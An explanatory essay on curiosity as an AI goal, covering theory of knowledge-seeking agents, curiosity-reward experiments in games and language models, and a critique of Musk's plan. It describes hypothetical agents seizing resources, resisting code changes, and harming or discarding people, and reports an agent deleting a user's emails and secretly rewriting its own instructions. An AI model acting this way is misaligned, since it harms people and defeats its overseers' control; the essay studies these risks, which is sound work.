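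The theorem applies to any event that the agent's observations could reveal, not only its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss human extinction, but the event could be the death of the last person. Either this would happen, or the agent would at some point permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to cause it. People would have to hope they could incapacitate the agent in time.

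A pure knowledge seeker isn't covered by the theorem because it doesn't collect reward. But two of the three best-known agents it does cover explore by seeking knowledge. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one of them, Inq, as more inclined to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. Cohen and colleagues say that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated. A knowledge seeker would avoid any trap it recognised, but it often has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether that action is a trap.

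The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI can stop exploring. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and another action may have begun to give a reward of 1. Trying the other action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so AIXI explores. After a failure at step 100, trying again is worth at most 0.46, so AIXI never does. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. People do much the same, because they rule out strange worlds in advance. Someone who knows a little physics doesn't need to jump off a roof repeatedly to check whether they will fall. An AI with sensible starting beliefs could be just as careful, but it would have no guarantee of learning everything.

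Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its next few actions. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This arrangement is promising because a human mentor would choose the experiments, but it is safe only if the mentor never chooses a disastrous one. Mentee seeks reward rather than knowledge for its own sake, and its curiosity only determines when it asks for help.

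### Irreversible experiments

A pure information seeker would have reason to finish studying something before destroying it. Suppose it could learn 1,000 bits from the living inhabitants of a city, and another 10 bits from an experiment that would kill them all. It could study them first and then run the fatal experiment, for a total of 1,010 bits. It would keep them alive only if it had to choose between the two. The value functions include all the information gained up to the last step of the agent's lifetime, so an agent that knew when that step would come would have reason to leave its most destructive experiments until just before it.

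Designers could perhaps deter an information-seeking agent from harming people by giving it a starting belief that it will never observe anything new after it harms someone. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that AIXI will follow any computable plan if its starting beliefs make it sure enough that departing from the plan means no reward ever again. The belief can be false, and AIXI will never find out, because a world with the punishment looks exactly like a world without it as long as AIXI follows the plan. But AIXI follows the plan only while it expects more than a minimum of reward from doing so. An information seeker would likewise have less and less to lose by harming someone as its harmless studies ran out of new results.

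### Questions that pay only once

The agent would run out of those studies, because it gains nothing from answering the same question a second time. If it becomes certain of a world that began with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, it has gained K bits in all. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), the information that a simpler kind of learner gains from a repeated action falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of times it has tried the action, so it learns about a hundredth as much from the hundredth attempt as from the first.

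This is good news if curiosity is only a bonus on top of another goal. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the bonus fades as the agent's beliefs settle, until the agent values outcomes as if there were no bonus. If the other goal is good for people, curiosity does no lasting damage to it. Designers also have a practical reason to include some curiosity. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* finds that seeking information reduces an agent's reward when its goal is fixed but helps when the goal may change, since information about how the world works is useful for any goal. A pure knowledge seeker, however, has no other goal to guide it once its curiosity fades.

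The information seeker may lose interest in people sooner than one would expect. It wants to know which world it is in, and the outcome of a chance event in a world it already understands doesn't help it find out. If it were certain of the statistical laws by which people's genes, memories and characters vary, the details of one more life would be like one more flip of the fair coin. The entropy seeker would value those details, but no more than it values static on a screen.

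### Resources and control

Both value functions add up information over an agent's whole lifetime, so an agent can sometimes learn more in total by first building better instruments, even if it learns nothing while it builds them. Suppose it has 100 steps left and can learn 1 bit per step with its current instruments. It could instead spend 50 steps acquiring land, electricity and laboratories, and anyone using that land would be an obstacle to it. If it then learned 10 bits per step, it would end up with 500 bits instead of 100.

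This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as power, are useful for almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from the point that free information can't make an agent's prospects worse, because the agent can always act as if it had never received it. The paper argues that power, on some idealised definitions, is useful for similar reasons. A knowledge seeker wants information for its own sake, but it still needs power to get it.

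*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent need not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. People with scruples, for example, may sometimes bend them without abandoning them for a great advantage. This is a fair objection to confident predictions about AIs in general, since an AI may have many values. It doesn't apply to the agents in this theory, which have no scruples and always take the plan with the highest value.

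Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further, arguing that power-seeking can result directly from an agent's own drives as well as being a means to later reward. Their argument uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight different outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a prisoner who gets the same outcome whatever he does has none. They argue that a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own behaviour ends up maximizing empowerment. They warn that even an "AI scientist" that seeks the truth purely out of curiosity could seek power.

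The warning is reasonable, but Hayashi and Takahashi's mathematics doesn't establish it. Empowerment and information gain are different quantities. An agent that fully understands a light switch has 1 bit of empowerment from it but learns nothing by flipping it. The agent can also gain information without any control, as when a letter arrives that it didn't ask for. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) treats the two as separate drives and combines them only by adding or multiplying them. Hayashi and Takahashi also write an estimate of empowerment as the true amount minus an error, and show that the error disappears as the agent learns. This means the estimate becomes accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses actions that increase its empowerment. The laboratory example is a better reason to expect a knowledge seeker to pursue power.

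*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion informally. It argues that an agent rewarded for learning benefits from seeing more, doing more and delegating more, and so has an incentive to expand its abilities. The paper presents this as desirable and recommends placing such agents in the physical world instead of in a computer sandbox, which would remove one of the simpler ways of containing them.

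### People and an agent that only wants to learn

People would probably survive the information seeker's early years, because it has a reason to avoid irreversible losses while it is still ignorant. An AI that maximized depth would lack that reason. But the better the information seeker understands something, the less reason it has to preserve it, and it would protect people only as a source of answers. A few thousand people might be enough to answer every question about the species, and the agent could use everyone else's land for laboratories. The entropy seeker would have no reason to keep even those few thousand once it had a good source of noise.

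The drug example shows how little welfare would count. Suppose the test that is right 90 per cent of the time uses cells in a dish, and the perfect test involves giving the drug to people. The information seeker values the first at 0.53 bits and the second at 1 bit. It could repeat the cell test until it was almost certain, but that would take time it could spend on other questions. If the drug were poisonous, the deaths would not reduce its score.

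Like Schmidhuber's agent, Orseau's would have a reason to control people, because it could learn about them faster that way. It would also have a reason to stop them from changing its code. Orseau presents it as a merit that his agent is completely autonomous and needs no teacher, but this also means that people would have no reward to withhold when they wanted it to stop.

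## Curiosity-driven agents that have been built and tested

Nobody can build Orseau's agents, but programmers have been building cruder curious agents since 1990. They have tested them in mazes and video games and, more recently, on mathematics problems. In most of these experiments, the designers want the agent to complete a task, and they add a small reward for novelty so that it keeps exploring when the task itself gives no reward. In a few experiments, curiosity is the agent's only reward, and these are better evidence about an AI that values learning for its own sake.

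### Early experiments

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in 1960 described curiosity as a drive that responds to novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Schmidhuber's first curious agents measured surprise by their prediction errors. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot dog on a baby's play mat and rewarded it for getting better at predicting. When it stopped improving at one activity, it moved on to a new one. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley built an agent that explored part of the video game Super Mario Bros. without receiving any points.

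### Fifty-four environments and no score

Pathak then joined researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere for a much bigger test. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018), they trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two three-dimensional mazes, and two simulated robots, one that juggled and one that walked like an ant.

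The agents earned their reward as follows:

1. One neural network reduces each picture on the screen to a short list of numbers, called features.
2. Another network predicts the features of the next picture from the current picture and the agent's action.
3. The agent's reward is the size of the error in that prediction.
4. The predicting network learns from the error, so the same event usually earns less the next time.

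In symbols, the reward is

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where x is the current picture, a is the action, f is the prediction, and φ(x′) is the list of features of the next picture.

The choice of features to predict made a large difference. Agents that tried to predict every pixel did badly everywhere, probably because trivial details dominated their prediction errors. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. The best features came from a network trained to guess which action the agent had taken between two pictures, and these also carried over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

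The researchers recorded the score but never showed it to the agents. Agents with the learned features outscored random play in about 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in about 70 per cent. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71 and 67 per cent, for most of the training period. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. The curious agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of Super Mario Bros. reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

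In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each brick that disappears makes the screen more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns points as a by-product of its curiosity. The researchers suggest that this happens often because game designers use new sights to lead players through a game. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

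If this explanation is right, the good scores are weak evidence that curiosity leads to good behaviour in general. People built these games so that exploring would help players succeed, but in a place like a hospital, the most surprising action need not be the best one for the patients.

### Death in Atari and a game of Pong without a winner

Game-playing agents usually receive a signal when the game ends, after which they can expect no more reward. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it reveals too much about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, death was to the agent another change of picture, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

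The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. If dying had taken them somewhere new each time, the same reward would have encouraged them to die.

In two-player Pong, one network with a separate output for each paddle controlled both sides, and curiosity was its only reward. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the Atari emulator could handle. The background then began to change colour at random, and the paddles stopped responding. When a curious agent played the game's built-in opponent, the games also got longer but the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play rather than trying to win.

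This resembles cooperation and is one of the more encouraging results for anyone who hopes a curious AI would keep people around. But each side was useful to the other only because it returned the ball, and a machine that returned it in more varied ways would have been a better partner.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors, like Schmidhuber's first agents, may watch random noise forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen that shows static or changes channel at random.

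Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received one point for reaching the goal, the room farthest away. It never found the goal without an added curiosity reward, but with one it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

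The television therefore delayed these agents but did not always trap them. However, they were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave that an agent with only the curiosity reward would not have had.

Two months later, the problem turned up in a real game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent of the same kind on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer searches an underground maze for treasure. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so an agent near the edge of a room couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while the same learning method without any curiosity averaged 2,497.

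Rewards for compression progress or information gain avoid this trap in theory, but measuring how much each observation improves a large network takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls reliable exploration despite such distractions an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, as Schmidhuber did in 1991.

### Dancing with skulls

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* mainly describes a way to measure novelty with less computation. A "target" network with random weights that never change turns each picture into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the pictures the agent has seen. Its error is small on familiar pictures and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a bonus for novelty. Because the target always produces the same numbers for the same picture, the agent doesn't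 have to predict a random event.

Montezuma's Revenge was a hard test because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that acts at random finds the key in the first room only once every few hundred thousand steps. In 2016 another team's agent had explored 15 rooms using a bonus based on how often it had seen similar pictures. With the new bonus as its only reward, an agent consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and in one run it found 21. With the game score added to its reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

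Average scores in six difficult games show how uneven the benefits were:

| Game | Score plus novelty bonus | Score only | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus may explain only part of the successes. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that the older counting bonus matched newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching 5,000 points, when all used the same modern learning method. The comparison left out some other techniques that had helped the 2018 agent.

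Burda and colleagues report (under the heading "Dancing with skulls") that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept going back to things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent had seen few of them and they still looked new.

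If so, the agent was seeking rarity, which its bonus measured, rather than danger itself. Close encounters with skulls are rare because they are dangerous. Likewise, fires, epidemics and bridge collapses are rare partly because people work hard to prevent them, so an AI with this kind of bonus would get more reward from them than from an ordinary working day.

The agent was also short-sighted. The first level has six doors and only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent had to save two keys for the two doors at the end, but it usually used its keys on the nearest doors. Experiments with an agent that can't save a key for later can't test the prediction that a knowledge seeker would gather resources before it started learning.

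### Novelty rewards in language models

Since 2025 many researchers have added similar bonuses to the training of language models. In a common method, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model tends to settle on a few approaches early and stop trying others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to encourage exploration in such training, several of which reward novelty directly.

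Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a model a bonus for solutions that it found surprising itself. Their measure of surprise, B, is high when the model had assigned low probabilities to the words it wrote. In the simpler version, the total reward is

r + ω · min(|r| / κ, αB)

where r is the reward for the answer, κ limits the size of the bonus, α scales the surprise, and ω sets how much the bonus counts at each stage of training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1. A right answer can then earn at most 1.33, and a wrong one can never do better than −0.67. However original a wrong answer is, it earns less than a dull right one.

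On four sets of mathematics problems, the bonus raised a small model's average score from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. The gain depended on reducing the bonus during training, since the average stayed at 48.2 when ω was constant. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because confident mistakes earned less than hesitant ones. In ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both.

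Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got worse results when they added a novelty bonus directly. When wrong answers could also earn the bonus, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward with what they call "novel garbage". When only right answers could earn it, the model's solutions became more varied but slightly less accurate. One small model averaged 45.1 per cent on mathematics with the bonus and 45.6 without it. Performance on general tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions fell modestly below its level before training, because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure losses in other abilities.

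To keep the novelty bonus away from the model that people would use, they trained a separate "explorer" with it, discarded the explorer's wrong and rambling solutions, and trained a "student" model on the rest. They then trained the student on correctness alone. After several rounds, the student's average rose to 51.8 per cent. The explorer could become quite erratic without doing much harm, because nobody would deploy it.

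Other teams also treat novelty as secondary to a task. *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct solutions, while *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds curiosity to a reward based on human preferences to get more varied answers. Sometimes the bonus isn't needed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a plain task reward expanded the range of problems that an information-seeking agent could solve more than a bonus for finding unusual sets of documents did, though the run with the bonus stopped early, after 700 of 1,000 steps.

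Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, object to calling most of this curiosity. The bonus in *CDE* measures how unusual the model's own words are, so the model can earn it without learning anything about the world. In their view, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions, choose actions it expects to learn from, and retain what it learns.

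By that standard, they find only a few curious systems built on language models. WorldLLM writes hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves, then looks for events that those hypotheses fail to predict. It receives no task reward. AutoDiscovery records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after testing it on real data, and favours lines of research that change these ratings the most. In both systems, curiosity is almost the only goal, but people choose the environment or supply the data.

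### Open-ended systems

Some researchers want machines that go on producing new things indefinitely, as evolution does. They call such systems open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer could not have predicted but can learn from. Television static doesn't count, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame.

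The worry about safety goes back at least to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which pointed out that the designer of an open-ended system controls its products only indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy. The system may reward something other than what the designer wants, and the agents it produces may pursue something different from either. Evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy sugar and use birth control.

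Ecoffet and his colleagues think that gap can be beneficial. In their view, most of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, would disappear if people devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible. An open-ended system might likewise produce agents that move beyond a crude goal, but those agents might also abandon a good one. The researchers ask whether such agents would recognise the moral worth of humans, and suggest studying how human morality evolved and whether it was likely to evolve.

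Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence from biology. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes shape the products of evolution afterwards. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The researchers offer few confident recommendations.

Later work has defined the problem more precisely but hasn't solved it. Sheth and colleagues argue that testing an open-ended system once can't establish that it is safe, because its later products will differ from those the testers saw. They also argue that such a system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two related problems as unsolved: how to preserve safety through a long series of updates, and how to evaluate safety when the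 evaluating system is also changing.

The reported incidents involve agents that only partly fit the definition. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts. Sheth and colleagues describe a case in which a user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, it compressed its notes and lost that instruction. It then began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

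Neither report shows that curiosity caused the harm. The agent that deleted the emails was continuing a task after losing a safety rule. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that agents can delete files or overwrite data while pursuing an ordinary goal. The second incident is more relevant because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can drift from the version its designers tested.

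Experiments on such drift have had mixed results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested picked up unsafe strategies when run as agents that accumulated memories and built their own tools. But agents that modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe. The Moltbook experiment covered only a few open-source models.

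So far, researchers have relied mainly on sandboxes to contain these systems. A sandbox is a closed environment with limited access to anything outside. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), in which language models invent strategies to use against one another, reports signs that its sandbox was sufficient. Its agents also repaired security holes as well as finding them. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that modifies itself inside a sandbox, but warns that such safeguards may become strained or unworkable as self-improving systems grow more capable.

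### Experiments with almost nobody in them

Hardly any of these experiments included a person whom the agent could help or harm. The agent that defeated the bosses in Super Mario Bros. and the agents that played long rallies in Pong sought out the situations they predicted worst, so their behavior showed neither cruelty nor kindness. A boss in Super Mario Bros. is an obstacle, like a wall or a pit.

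Atari games also can't show whether a curious AI would protect people as a source of knowledge. Everything the agent destroys comes back when the game restarts, so the agent never has to decide whether to preserve something it could not replace.

We learn even less about curiosity as a value from experiments that also use a task reward. When designers cap the curiosity bonus, reduce it during training or confine it to a model they will discard, the finished system's treatment of people depends mostly on its other goals. These precautions are reassuring about curiosity as a training aid, but designers can take them only because they have some other standard of success, which an AI that valued only learning would lack.

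A better test would include simulated people whose injuries are permanent and who can tell the agent to stop. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a simple exercise that could serve as a starting point, in which a system must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. The designers would have to add the rule against crashing, because a system that seeks only novelty would treat a first crash as another new behaviour.

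## Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk wants to make curiosity the basic value of a superintelligent AI, whereas most programmers use it to help an agent learn something else. He launched a company, xAI, in 2023 to build such an AI, and its main product so far is a chatbot called Grok. He argues that an AI that wants to understand the universe will keep people around because they are interesting.

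### Musk's statements from 2023 to 2026

Musk explained the idea in a live audio talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system, even combined, were probably less interesting than humanity.

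The blogger Scott Alexander quotes more of Musk's reasoning in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He didn't want to program morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose. He also feared that an AI trained to be good might flip and do the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games.

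Alexander sympathised with the first worry but not the second. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen it do the opposite. He added that if training could backfire like this, an AI trained to be curious might come to prefer moon dust to cities.

In January 2024 Musk called his religion one of curiosity and gave it as a reason for wanting more humans in space (Mollman, 2024, *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'*). In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview on 5 February 2026 (*Elon Musk*, 2026), he said that AI should have values that cause intelligence to spread through the universe. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and humans eventually to make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence. He wanted people to be "along for the ride", but did not think they would be in charge.

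The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether such protection was the best people could hope for. Musk said Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and mentioned Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in plenty alongside much more intelligent machines.

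By October Musk seems to have accepted the comparison. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of his interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, summarises him as expecting superintelligence to treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance without actively ruling them. He still named truth and curiosity as the most important principles for AI.

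Musk has also added beauty to the list. The quotation site Quotewise records an undated remark that an AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty "will care about us". On this view, truth would keep the AI sane, curiosity would make it foster humanity, and beauty would make the future great. It is hard to see how beauty would keep people safe, since Moore's beautiful world had nobody in it. Someone would also have to choose whose taste to give the AI, and Musk wanted to avoid that kind of choice when he asked whose morality to program.

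### More interesting than what?

Musk's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. xAI can build a superintelligent AI whose main goal is to understand the universe.
2. To that AI, a world with people is more interesting than the same world without them.
3. The AI will keep anything that is more interesting than its absence.
4. Therefore, the AI will keep people.

The second premise is plausible, since people do more varied things than rocks, but whether it holds depends on what the AI finds interesting. Alexander imagines an AI that decides fingerprints are the most complex thing about people, and that human food is a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

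The third premise is much weaker, because the AI could look for something more interesting than people, just as Yudkowsky's AI would look for something more complex than parental love. Suppose a city is worth 100 units of interest to the AI, bare rock on the same site would be worth 1, and some newly designed form of life there would be worth 150. Musk compares the city only with bare rock, but a maximally curious AI would also consider the new form of life and prefer it to the city.

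In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel objected that people may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He said that if the AI eliminated humanity, it would gain only a few more robots, all identical to the ones it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop.

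This is a better argument than the one from 2023, because it compares people with what the AI would gain by getting rid of them. But it depends on the robots being all alike, and Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. The argument is also a better reason to keep a varied sample of people than to keep everyone, as is Vidal and Delahaye's defence of rare species.

Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok who its "daddy" is and tell it not to forget to expand human consciousness. If curiosity would make an AI want to expand human consciousness, it shouldn't need the reminder, and an AI that obeyed the reminder would be protecting people because Musk had told it to.

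A commitment to truth doesn't ensure that an AI would care about people either. Patel observed that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so someone can be rigorous about physics and still serve a terrible cause. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't show that understanding physics makes anyone care about human beings.

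### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander sums up his main objection by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might find both interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

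Even an AI that began by helping people flourish could lose interest, as Schmidhuber also expects. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. He suspects that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

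Musk described something similar in the February interview, though he was talking about whether the universe is a simulation. He said that people stop a simulation when it becomes boring, and that anyone simulating our world would probably do the same, so only interesting worlds survive. If a curious AI applied this rule to real people, they would have to remain interesting to stay alive.

Many very curious scientists don't dissect their neighbours, mostly because of sympathy, law and research ethics, though such experiments could answer some of their questions. Their restraint therefore doesn't answer Alexander's objection. Chimpanzees have had less of that protection. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on them only in 2015. Perhaps a million lived in the wild in 1900, and fewer than 300,000 probably do now. The people who set up reserves for them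 are usually curious about them, but also care about the animals or their forests. Musk's comparison relies on values that he hasn't included in his plan.

Alexander's third objection is that an AI may not need to keep people alive to study them. It could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. It might use crude simulations if they took fewer resources, much as the computer game SimCity represents citizens as little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, experiment on the copies until it lost interest, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

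Whether anyone would survive this depends partly on whether a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Alexander doesn't know, and he says the AI wouldn't care. If the simulations were not conscious, everyone would be dead. If they were, humanity would survive in a sense, but the AI could pause, edit or delete anyone, or put the same person through a famine a thousand times.

### A history that nobody can rerun

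The best reply on Musk's behalf is that an AI that didn't know what it would want to ask in ten thousand years would have a reason to keep humanity as well as a scan of it. A scan records only what its designer thought to include, and human history has happened only once, as far as anyone knows. If the AI destroyed humanity and later thought of a question the scan couldn't answer, it could not go back to find the answer.

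But having only one history also limits anyone who studies it. Historians can't find out whether the Roman Empire would have lasted longer without its plagues, because they can't rerun history without them. A thousand simulations of Rome could help answer that. So the AI, like Orseau's information seeker, might have a reason to preserve the real world only until it had studied it thoroughly.

A second reply is that people are hard to predict. To find out what eight billion people will do next century, the AI might have to simulate them in so much detail that it would be easier to watch them. That would count against Alexander's crude simulations. The strength of this reply depends on what the AI wants to know. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and an AI might likewise be satisfied with general laws of human behaviour. Unpredictability alone also isn't enough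 to make people worth watching, since television static is less predictable than any person.

Neither reply gives the AI a reason to leave people alone. An AI persuaded by either one could still experiment on people while keeping them alive. If it worried about losing its only sample, it might set some people aside as a backup and be most careful with them.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

A third reply is that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the Earth, which catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI could surround the Sun with solar panels, leave a small hole for the Earth and lose almost none of the light.

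Yudkowsky answers this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. He would have to want something the money could buy. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about anything on Earth would not leave a hole for sunlight to reach it, because the AI would do slightly better without one.

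Trade with the AI wouldn't necessarily protect people. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but not always enough to cover the cost of their hay, and their owners sent many of them to the glue factory. Similarly, for trade to protect people, they would have to produce more with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could.

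Yudkowsky argues against the claim that AIs will leave people alone simply because the solar system is big. A curious AI is a different case because it would want something from Earth, and he accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. Whether the AI spared people would depend on whether they were worth the sunlight Earth receives. Suppose the AI could learn a trillion facts a year by using all of the Sun's light. Earth's share would then be worth about 450 facts a year. At first, people could easily teach it more than that. After some thousands of years of close study they might not, and then the AI would have no reason to keep letting sunlight through to Earth.

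The AI could also keep people alive with far fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Five thousand people would need only 500 kilowatts. If the AI wanted people as a source of knowledge, it would look for the way to keep enough of them that used the fewest resources, and that is unlikely to require a whole planet with its forests, oceans and cities.

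*On Eating the Sun* adds that an AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an AI could use it to build computers. It would then have to light the Earth some other way. With perfect efficiency, this would take about two kilograms of matter per second. An AI with a whole star could easily spare that much if it wanted to.

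### Would an AI become curious by itself?

The first premise would be easier to defend if every sufficiently intelligent AI were bound to become curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this is unlikely. They agree that any capable AI will investigate things, but they distinguish investigating from enjoying it or valuing it for its own sake.

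An AI can decide what to investigate without feeling curious, by estimating the value of information, meaning how much an answer is likely to help with its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a discoloured patch of ground that might hide treasure. Suppose the chance of treasure is 1 per cent, the treasure is worth 1,000 and digging costs 5. Digging yields 10 on average, which is more than it costs, so the AI digs. If it finds nothing under many such patches and lowers its estimate to 0.1 per cent, digging yields only 1 on average, so it stops.

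People might object that curiosity often proves useful in ways nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice this and set aside some time for questions with no obvious use. It might do this better than people, whose instincts predate science. People were long satisfied with explaining lightning by an angry god, and many students now find the correct explanation boring, although it is much more useful.

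An AI that values information only as a means will stop looking when it has enough. In another of their examples, an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying different kinds. Once further improvements become negligible, it makes the best one over and over until the end of time. It knows a human would be bored, but doesn't care.

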